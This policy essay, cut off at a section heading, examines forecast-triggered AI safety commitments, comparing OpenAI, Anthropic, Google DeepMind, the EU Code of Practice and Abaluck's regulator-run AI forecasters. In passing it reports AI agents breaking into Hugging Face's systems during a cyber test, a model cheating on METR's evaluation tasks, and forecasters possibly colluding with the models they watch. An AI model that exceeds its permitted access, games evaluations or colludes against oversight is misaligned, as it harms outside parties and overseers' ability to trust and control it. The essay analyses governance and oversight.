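# Pre-registered forecasts and probability cutoffs in AI safety commitments

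## How a forecast-triggered commitment works

A forecast-triggered commitment is an AI developer's promise to put specified safeguards in place when a forecast gives a high enough probability that one of its models will reach a dangerous capability. The developer states its forecasting method and the probability cutoff in advance. The duty can therefore begin before any model has the capability, even if no model ever gets it. No developer appears to have fully adopted such a commitment. The idea builds on the simpler and widely used if-then commitment, in which the duty begins when tests show that an existing model has the capability.

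### If-then commitments

The standard account of if-then commitments is Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led a rewrite of the AI company Anthropic's own policy. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them.

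His running example concerns weapons of mass destruction. X is the ability to advise a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Y requires that even determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that cannot ensure both should not deploy or store the model.

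Karnofsky calls X a "tripwire capability". The more common term is "capability threshold", which means the level of a dangerous capability at which a company's framework requires stronger safeguards. A crossing occurs when a model reaches that level. Anthropic published the first framework of this type in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have also built on the frameworks.

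The mechanism worked for one model release in April 2026 and failed to trigger for another. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" after evaluations that included a cyber test called TLO, which the model completed in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI then introduced deployment safeguards and a restricted-access program. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats this as a commitment that worked. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same test in 6 of 10 attempts, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

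### Why observing a crossing can be too late

Developers look for crossings by running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. During training, they can run them on a checkpoint, a saved state of the unfinished model. The most direct test in the weapons example would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build a weapon, but that would be irresponsible. Researchers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive. Most evaluations in use when Karnofsky wrote were simpler, such as sets of questions on chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on those is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but doing well on them doesn't show that it would make one.

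Easy tests therefore lose their value as models improve. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed "limit evals" as a backstop, which are the hardest relevant tests that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passes them might still lack the capability in the real world, but the developer would have no practical test left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has crossed the tripwire, and act on it.

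All of this happens after the fact, and the delay can be long. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer's best model has a time horizon of 4 hours, meaning that it completes, at a stated success rate, tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours. The developer's capability threshold is a time horizon of 12 hours. The developer is starting a 180-day training run, evaluates a checkpoint every 45 days, and needs 90 days to build the safeguards that the threshold calls for.

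Suppose the model passes the 12-hour threshold just after the evaluation on day 45. The developer detects the crossing at the next evaluation, on day 90, starts work on the safeguards that day, and finishes on day 180. It has then held a model past the threshold for 135 days without the protection it promised. This is the worst case if evaluations take no time and never miss a crossing, with up to 45 days to detect the crossing and 90 days to build the safeguards. Real evaluations may not meet those assumptions, so the gap could be longer.

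Even with daily evaluations, the longest gap would still be 91 days, because most of it is lead time, the time needed to put the safeguards in place after the commitment is triggered. Long lead times are normal for these commitments. Karnofsky's examples of suitable safeguards are reliable resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and strong security for model weights, and both may take a lot of preparation and even new research. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, he notes, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible and doesn't need an if-then commitment.

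The first of two familiar remedies is to pause. The hypothetical developer could stop training on day 90 and wait until day 180 before it resumed or released anything. This does nothing about the 45 days before it noticed, and someone could still steal the weights during the pause. A pause is also expensive enough that a company may not go through with it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and Williams and Freund wrote that they had already thought a pause unlikely.

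The other remedy is to leave a buffer by setting the alarm below the threshold of real concern. Under its original policy, Anthropic was to evaluate models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model's training, and aim for a sixfold buffer. The buffer was wider than the interval between tests so that a model would not go from below the alarm to past the threshold without a test in between.

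Buffers are sensible, but setting one requires a forecast about the speed of progress. If the hypothetical developer sets the alarm at 6 hours, the model might pass 6 hours just after an evaluation, and the developer would again need 45 days to notice and 90 days to build. The alarm comes early enough only if the model takes at least 135 days to get from 6 hours to 12. Whoever chose 6 hours has assumed that it will, probably without writing that forecast down.

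### The rule and its parts

A forecast-triggered commitment makes that forecast explicit. As a rule:

*If the declared procedure gives P(crossing by date T) > c, then action A is due by date D.*

The parts are these:

- **The crossing** is the event to forecast. For the hypothetical developer it is the model in training reaching a 12-hour time horizon.
- **T** is the last date that the forecast covers, for instance day 180.
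- **The declared procedure** is the forecasting method, together with the rules on data and the schedule, all of which the developer fixes and records before it makes the forecast.
- **c** is the cutoff, the probability above which the commitment fires.
- **A** is the action, here the safeguards that take 90 days to build.
- **D** is the deadline for having them in place.

The condition before the comma is the forecast trigger. A complete commitment also needs a rule for forecasts that change during training, a way for others to verify that the developer followed its procedure, and terms for what the developer will disclose.

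The gain from a forecast trigger depends on when the crossing happens. The table compares the ordinary rule, under which an evaluation starts the 90 days of work, with a forecast trigger that fires on day 0.

| Crossing on day | Evaluation that shows it | Days unprotected, ordinary rule | Days unprotected, forecast trigger fires on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | day 45 | 105 | 60 |
| 46 | day 90 | 134 | 44 |
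| 100 | day 135 | 125 | 0 |
| 170 | day 180 | 100 | 0 |

If the commitment triggers on day 0, it closes the gap for any crossing from day 90 onwards but only shortens it for an earlier crossing. To be safe against a crossing in the first weeks, the developer would have to make the forecast and start building as early as 90 days before the run begins.

A forecast trigger provides this protection but weakens the two features that made if-then commitments attractive. The first is that they fix who acts and how "without needing to predict when", as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) puts it. The second is that people who expect dangerous capabilities next year can sign the same text as people who think they will never arrive. A forecast trigger requires a prediction, so the two camps have to agree on a forecasting method, even if they disagree on the forecast itself.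 A method that leans towards fast or slow progress will look like a concession to one side.

An advantage of if-then commitments, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is that they need not slow development while their conditions are unmet, apart from the work of designing and running the tests. With a forecast trigger, however, the developer may spend 90 days and a good deal of money on safeguards for a threshold that is never crossed (a false alarm). The opposite error is a miss, in which the threshold is crossed but the forecast did not trigger the commitment in time. Ordinary if-then commitments can also produce both errors when tests mislead, but a forecast adds uncertainty about the future to uncertainty about the test.

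### Three different probabilities

P(crossing by date T) is easy to confuse with two other probabilities that come up in the same discussions.

One is the probability that the present model has already crossed the threshold, which is uncertain because measurement is imperfect. The hypothetical developer's figure of 4 hours has a margin of error, and better prompts, further training or more tools might get better performance from the model than its testers did. Karnofsky concedes in his Carnegie Endowment primer that it will probably never be possible to rule out a crossing entirely. Developers do act on this kind of doubt. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This precaution concerned an existing model and required no forecast.

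The probability in the rule concerns a model that is still in training or that the developer has not begun to train. Better testing of today's model helps with the starting point but cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on how much the model will improve by date T. Our hypothetical developer might estimate a 1% chance that its 4-hour model has already crossed the threshold undetected, but a 40% chance that the new model will cross it by day 180. If someone asked about the coming run, answering "1%" would be badly misleading, even though that figure is correct for the current model.

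A forecast can also estimate the probability that harm will follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and calls a capability only an imperfect proxy for it. Much of the risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, what they can do and want to do, and how well society has prepared. The paper uses "risk threshold" to mean a limit on harm itself. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

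The cutoff c applies to the chance of a crossing, not the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer sets its cutoff at 40%, the chance of a crossing is also 40%, and an unprotected model past the threshold would have a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe within a year. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.40 × 0.01, or 0.4%. The cutoff alone doesn't show how much risk the developer is accepting, because working that out also takes an estimate of the 1% and of how bad the catastrophe would be.

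Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and to inform decisions but not determine them. The same advice may count against a forecast trigger, which is a strict rule based on an estimate. But the case for relying on forecasts is somewhat better for crossings than for catastrophes. Catastrophes are rare and leave little data, whereas the hypothetical developer's forecast can be checked against an evaluation on day 180, and the next forecast after the next run. This is a reason to expect that crossing forecasts could become reliable, but it doesn't show that they already are.

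The definition of a capability can also include a probability. In his weapons example, Karnofsky suggests reading "substantial chance" as "greater than 10 percent." That number describes how often an attacker would succeed with the model's help. It is unrelated to c, as is the success rate in a time horizon.

### Pre-registration

The developer must declare the whole procedure because, if it promises only a cutoff, it can still choose its forecast. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a level of risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit set in advance prevents this. But they add that a fixed limit also strengthens the incentive to produce a low estimate. According to Williams and Freund, one of Anthropic's stated reasons for the 2026 revision was a similar incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would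 have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

Scientists use pre-registration to address a closely related problem. Researchers record their questions and analysis plan before they see the data, in what the Association for Psychological Science's *Research Preregistration 101* describes as a date-stamped, uneditable file in an online archive. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) explain in *The preregistration revolution* that this is needed because hindsight bias and other ordinary habits of reasoning lead people to mistake an explanation they found afterwards for a prediction they tested. Pre-registration removes the freedom to choose the analysis after seeing the result. Suppose the hypothetical developer has a cutoff of 20% and three defensible ways of extrapolating from its checkpoints, which give 12%, 22% and 35%. If it can choose a method after calculating all three, it can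 report 12% and avoid the safeguards, but if it registered the second method beforehand, it must apply them. The Center for Open Science calls planning ahead "necessary but not sufficient" because researchers can plan many tests and then discuss only a convenient few. A developer could do the same if it registered all three methods without saying which one counts. Researchers may still run unplanned analyses if they label them as exploratory, and a developer could likewise publish other forecasts alongside the declared one. Registration does not make the declared forecast accurate, and whether people keep to their registered plans is a separate, empirical question.

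## What company frameworks, EU rules and published proposals say about forecasts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set capability thresholds and check them against evaluation results. Forecasts play a minor role, usually through words such as "likely", "nearing" or "expect". In a few places, most clearly in OpenAI's framework, those words create obligations.

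### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

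OpenAI uses forecasts to help decide which models its framework covers. The framework applies to any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with, which usually means testing shortly before release. But if OpenAI's "forecasts and threat models" suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, OpenAI will choose a checkpoint and apply the framework to it, so the forecast leads to earlier testing but doesn't replace it.

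The next clause goes further by committing OpenAI to start work on the relevant safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even without a formal finding that it has crossed it. This resembles a forecast trigger, since a judgment of probability leads to an action, and it deals directly with lead time. But OpenAI commits only to starting the work and sets no date for finishing it, so having one engineer draft a plan would arguably satisfy the clause.

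OpenAI's wording is stronger for Critical capabilities. Models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical require additional safeguards during development. Read literally, this means a forecast alone is enough to require them. For each Critical threshold, OpenAI also promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI ties this halt to the capability itself, and it is unclear whether a forecast would be enough to trigger it.

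OpenAI also reasons about lead time in its self-improvement category. It says that Critical self-improvement will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and that the company must have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. High therefore serves as a buffer, but only if the time between High and Critical is long enough to finish this work, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how long that will be.

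OpenAI doesn't state who makes the forecasts in these clauses, what data they use, how far ahead they look, or what probability counts as "likely". One employee could read the word as 30% and another as 70%, and both would be following the text. OpenAI does set "indicative thresholds" for its automated evaluations, which are levels of performance chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold, but it hasn't done the same for forecasts. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, weighs the evidence as a whole and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related complaint that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

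Version 2 appears to be the latest version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to "evolve" it, and at the end of September was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These reviews give OpenAI more points at which to stop, but they examine the model and safeguards as they are at the time.

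### The Astra case

The Critical threshold had its first real test in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its research workloads. Astra, an unreleased model, played no part in the break-in, but it is hard to tell which of OpenAI's later pauses were responses to the break-in and which were responses to Astra.

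On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and put monitors on every use of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

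On August 18, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and "preliminary evidence" about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had already determined that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI still wrote that day that it "may" be.

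OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and made the designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With experts directing the assessment, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release.

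OpenAI restricted the model throughout the 25 days between "cannot rule out" and "meets", so it acted before it was sure. But the uncertainty was about a model that already existed and that OpenAI had tested. In the three posts, OpenAI does not mention an earlier forecast that Astra would reach Critical or explain how much doubt was enough to act on. There was some cutoff, but nobody outside the company knows what it was, because "cannot rule out" could describe a 3% chance or a 60% chance.

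A forecast trigger with a horizon of several months could have moved some of OpenAI's security work and framework revision into the spring, provided that the forecasters had anticipated Astra. OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, six months before the Astra announcement, but in August it still had to hold back its largest run while it raised the security of its training environment. In April 2025 it had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet the September designation still linked to the April 2025 version.

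OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls throughout August, and by the time it declared a crossing, it already had safeguards that it considered sufficient. The halt clause creates an incentive to delay such a declaration, a problem Anthropic had cited when it revised its own policy. Nothing in OpenAI's posts suggests that it delayed for that reason, and the extra tests were worth doing, but a duty tied to a forecast could have taken effect before they were finished.

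OpenAI has also used a cruder method than forecasting. In December 2025, it announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Two months later, it deployed the first model that it treated as High. This presumption is like a forecast trigger with a cutoff near zero, but it needs no forecasting procedure and a low estimate cannot override it. It causes a false alarm for every model that falls short of High, which is tolerable when the safeguards carry over to the next model. The same presumption would be much harder to tolerate for Critical because, combined with the halt clause, it could stop the company from training anything.

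### Anthropic's buffers and the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic could not confidently make the forecast behind the sixfold buffer in its first policy. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, it admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary". This is useful evidence because Anthropic had full access to its own models and a written reason to make the forecast.

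Later versions required less precision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed deployment under existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. How far is sufficient depends on how fast models improve, so the policy still relied on a forecast, but no longer one that anyone could check.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the policy's purpose. The current text separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this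 situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The company loosened its commitment partly because of this forecast about its rivals, but attached no probability to it.

One of the remaining thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, still depends partly on expectations. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic will also count it as crossed if "we observe or expect" a doubling in the speed of AI progress, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one, so if an ordinary year multiplies effective compute by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81. Judging whether progress has doubled requires an estimate of how fast it would have been without much help from AI.

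This is a kind of forecast trigger, because Anthropic could declare a crossing based only on what it expects. After a crossing, it must obtain an outside review of its next Risk Report (a regular public assessment of its models' dangers) if it has redacted the report significantly. If Anthropic has such a model or will "imminently" develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will also require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development as needed.

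That last rule reverses the burden of proof in OpenAI's handling of Astra. OpenAI restricted the model because it could not rule out danger, whereas Anthropic must delay only when it can more or less rule out competition. If Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, the rule does not require it to delay. The company has since clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing.

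### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to one, and sets an "alert threshold" designed to flag when a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. An alert is therefore a forecast about the period between assessments.

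The alert can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information, but the framework attaches no probability to it. When a model triggers the alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on the framework's safeguards. But if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. The company can also test more often or adjust the alert if progress speeds up and the buffer is no longer adequate.

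There are good reasons to raise an alarm threshold that was set too low. But the people who set it decide whether to raise it after it has been crossed, when they know what they would have to give up to comply. A procedure declared in advance could keep this flexibility by specifying what evidence would justify a change. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, version 2.0, came closer to using a probability. It said the company intended, "where appropriate", to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training of models that might show an exceptional jump in capabilities.

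### Have if-then commitments failed?

Anthropic's rewrite is the main example for people who think so. In comments on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The critic argued that if Anthropic had meant all along to keep its promises only when others made similar ones, it could have written that into the policy. Others had claimed that the old text never made clear when Anthropic would pause. The critic replied that it did, and that the company's later decision to change the text is a separate matter.

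Anthropic answers that it always intended to revise the policy over time, and that one company cannot control a risk that depends on several companies. It also counts some of the old policy's effects as successes, especially the pressure that public goals put on teams to finish safety work. Anthropic tries to keep that pressure under the new policy by publishing roadmaps, though it describes the goals in them as "not hard commitments".

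Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. The commitments led companies to prepare safeguards, as with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did slow down over Astra while its competitors were still racing. But the commitments have not bound a company that no longer wanted to keep them. A forecast trigger wouldn't fix this, and it might make the commitment harder to keep, because a company would have to make sacrifices before anyone could show that its model is dangerous. It does address a different criticism, that promises based on observed capabilities take effect too late.

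### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires forecasts from companies that sign its safety and security chapter. The code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must write a framework that divides each serious risk into tiers. Under Measure 1.1, they must also estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

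A distribution would supply most of what a forecast trigger needs. Suppose the hypothetical developer reports a 10% chance of a crossing by day 90, 40% by day 180 and 70% by day 360. Anyone can then see that a commitment with a 25% cutoff and a 180-day horizon should trigger. A range such as "in 6 to 18 months" is much less useful, because it could cover half of the developer's probability or nearly all of it.

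However, Measure 1.1 ties no action to the estimate. The company must describe the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier, which is the usual if-then arrangement, and the forecast is there to help with planning. A company that expects its model to reach a tier next month has the same duties under this measure as one that expects this in three years.

Outsiders may not see the estimates either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework the company wrote for the code, sets out tiers for cyber offense, weapons and loss of control but gives no timelines for reaching them. Any estimates would be in the full version, which goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The third cyber tier is worded almost exactly like the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so a published timeline for it would have been a public forecast of what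 happened with Astra.

The code also lets companies consider aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates made jointly with other developers. The Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the code, discussed aggregate forecasts in March 2026. A shared forecast would be harder for any one company to bias in its own favor. But it would probably describe the industry's progress in general, and a commitment has to take effect for a particular company's model. A developer six months ahead of the others would need to adjust the shared figure, and so would regain some discretion over the forecast.

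### Abaluck's proposal for AI forecasters

The most complete published design, *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026), gives the forecasts to a regulator. Abaluck first criticizes Karnofsky's tripwires on the grounds that the capabilities developers measure may be poor proxies for danger, or that a dangerous change may come first in something nobody is measuring.

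Abaluck proposes that a government agency or an outside body build several AI forecasters on different frontier models and give them read-only access to AI laboratories' internal work. Each forecaster would independently estimate the chance of specified dangerous events, such as a biological disaster, over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If the probability got too high, regulators would step in. He thinks the most natural response is a pause on frontier development, followed by an extensive human audit.

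The forecasts are conditional on the laboratory carrying on with its current or planned work. Suppose the forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 15%, regulators order a pause, and the chance falls to 1% because of the pause. An unconditional forecast would then make it seem safe to restart work, which would raise the risk again. Abaluck's forecasters would instead estimate the risk if work resumed, and regulators would lift the pause only when that figure had fallen for a fixed period.

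It is not yet known whether AI systems can forecast this well, as Abaluck acknowledges. He analyzed results from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, using Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. The best models have improved since 2024 and now seem to forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but they still trail superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy. The human forecasts all come from one set of questions in July 2024, so he had to compare them with newer models indirectly, using older models tested in both periods. Most questions that resolve quickly enough to score are also very different from questions about an unprecedented catastrophe.

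He therefore wants the forecasters to show that they are accurate on easier events before anyone relies on them. They could predict the release dates of new models or the benchmark scores of unreleased ones, and regulators could check whether inside information helps the forecasters beat superforecasters and prediction markets. They could also forecast early signs of self-improvement, such as how much a new model can speed up the training of another. Until AI forecasters match the best humans, he would supplement them with less frequent human forecasts.

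The forecasters might cooperate with the models they watch, so Abaluck would use forecasting models of varied origin and hide from the laboratories which ones were in use. To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would run in sealed environments and release only probabilities, plus explanations for regulators. Companies that deliberately concealed information could face civil penalties, the loss of permission to train or deploy, and in some cases criminal charges.

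Abaluck leaves the cutoff to separate analysis. He wants a fixed rule for combining different risks into a headline figure and suggests the largest single risk as one possibility, but doesn't settle on it. The choice of rule could decide whether development stops. With three independent risks of 4% each, the largest is 4%, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, so only the second figure would exceed a 10% cutoff. He also has no full answer to models that hide code from the forecasters, and he notes that a high forecast can show that some action is needed without showing which action would help.

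His proposal also differs from a company's forecast-triggered commitment because most of its headline events are harms. The doubts that Koessler and colleagues raised about estimating catastrophes therefore apply in full to forecasts of these events. A developer could use the same method to forecast threshold crossings instead.

The table compares what each text supplies towards a complete commitment.

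| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code, Measure 1.1 | Abaluck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | High and Critical thresholds | Capability thresholds, one partly based on expected progress | Critical Capability Levels | Exceeding the highest risk tier reached so far | Mainly harms, plus self-improvement |
| Forecast horizon | None stated | None stated | Until the next full assessment | The company estimates the date | 1, 3, 6 and 12 months |
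| Forecasting procedure | None | None | Early warning evaluations, but no fixed forecasting method | Company's choice, with reasons | Several AI forecasters, validated first |
| Cutoff | "Likely" or "forecasted", no number | "Expect", no number | Alert level, no probability | None | Left open |
| Action | Start safeguards work; add safeguards during development for Critical | Outside review in some cases; delay if clearly in the lead | Assessment and response plan | None tied to the estimate | Pause and audit |
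| Revised forecasts | No rule | No rule | Alert level may move | No rule for changing safeguards | Frequent updates and a condition for ending the pause |
| Outside checks | At OpenAI's discretion | Roughly yearly review of procedure | Where appropriate | AI Office sees the framework | Outside body makes the forecasts |

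## Defining the event that is forecast

Many capability thresholds are worded too vaguely to determine whether a forecast came true. In an early version of OpenAI's framework, one threshold was whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training who want to create a chemical, biological or nuclear threat. One of Google DeepMind's was whether a model could "significantly" enable a non-expert. Karnofsky collected these wordings in 2024 and noted that they leave a lot of room for interpretation. This vagueness did little harm while models still failed easy tests.

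If an event is vaguely defined, forecasts of it are hard to interpret even before the outcome is known. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of "meaningful assistance to novices" by day 180 at 10% and 50%. They may disagree about how fast the model will improve, or they may agree about that but disagree about what counts as meaningful assistance. One may accept good answers to biology questions, while the other wants to see a novice complete a difficult laboratory task. On day 180, both could claim to have been right because the forecast didn't specify which definition applied.

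*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the sensible standard in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. A forecast likewise needs to be about a result that two judges would read the same way.

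### What to specify

The table shows how the hypothetical developer might define its crossing. All the entries are invented.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Any checkpoint of the run that starts on day 0 |
| Test | The task suite and analysis code archived on day 0 |
| Effort | Two weeks of work on prompts and tools, with a stated computing budget for each attempt |
| Score | A time horizon of at least 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with cheating counted as failure |
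| Deadline | Day 135 |
| Judge | A named outside evaluator |

The test entry has to cover the analysis as well as the tasks, because both can change the result. In METR's March review of its own time-horizon method (METR, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, one minute short of the hypothetical 12-hour threshold. METR had just corrected an error that inflated the figures for strong models, and without that correction the model would have exceeded the threshold. When the publicly available tasks were excluded, the figure was 7 hours 11 minutes.

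METR models the chance that an AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t* as σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *h* is the time horizon at 50% success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and can raise *h*. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show only successes on tasks under 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better.

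The success rate matters even more. Under the same model, the time horizon at 80% success is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which was only a little over one hour for Opus 4.6. A "12-hour threshold" with no stated success rate could therefore refer to the horizon at 50% success or at 80% success, which are very different.

Tests also change. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Its estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks. If the hypothetical developer has to replace its test during a run, it can give both versions to the same models and record how the scores correspond, but it needs to declare this procedure beforehand.

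Even with everything else fixed, the measurement is noisy. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so the developer must say whether the central estimate or the top of the range counts. If the top counts, a central estimate of 6 hours could be enough to cross a 12-hour threshold. Forecasters also have to allow for the noise, because they are predicting a measured score, and a model slightly below 12 hours could test slightly above it.

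The effort entry concerns elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), evaluations can show when a model reaches a threshold only if evaluators do enough elicitation. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators try the model on a small set of tasks, choose the software that gives it tools, and fix spurious failures. Then they run it six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on how much text it generates.

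A developer that puts too little effort into its evaluations will get lower scores and fewer crossings. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. "No crossing" therefore means only that evaluators did not reach the cutoff score with the stated effort, so the definition should set a minimum level of effort.

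A scoring rule that looks clear still needs a judge. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Under the table's rule, the 11.3-hour figure would apply and the threshold would not be crossed, but someone would have to decide which attempts were cheating.

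### Abaluck's five components

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, two prediction markets. His template has five components, and his example is a biological disaster involving a future OpenAI model:

- **Conditioning event:** OpenAI releases GPT-7 for general use before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards.
- **Outcome and severity:** an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people.
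- **Deadline:** June 1, 2029.
- **Scope:** deaths anywhere in the world.
- **Causal role:** access to GPT-7 was a substantial contributing factor, or the incident would not have happened without it.

The definition of a crossing doesn't need to specify a geographic scope or a causal role. This is an advantage because, after an epidemic, investigators might argue for years over whether a chatbot contributed. But the definition does need to specify the test, its version and the elicitation effort, which aren't among the five components on Abaluck's list. The list also omits a judge, which both kinds of forecast need.

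### Setting the deadline

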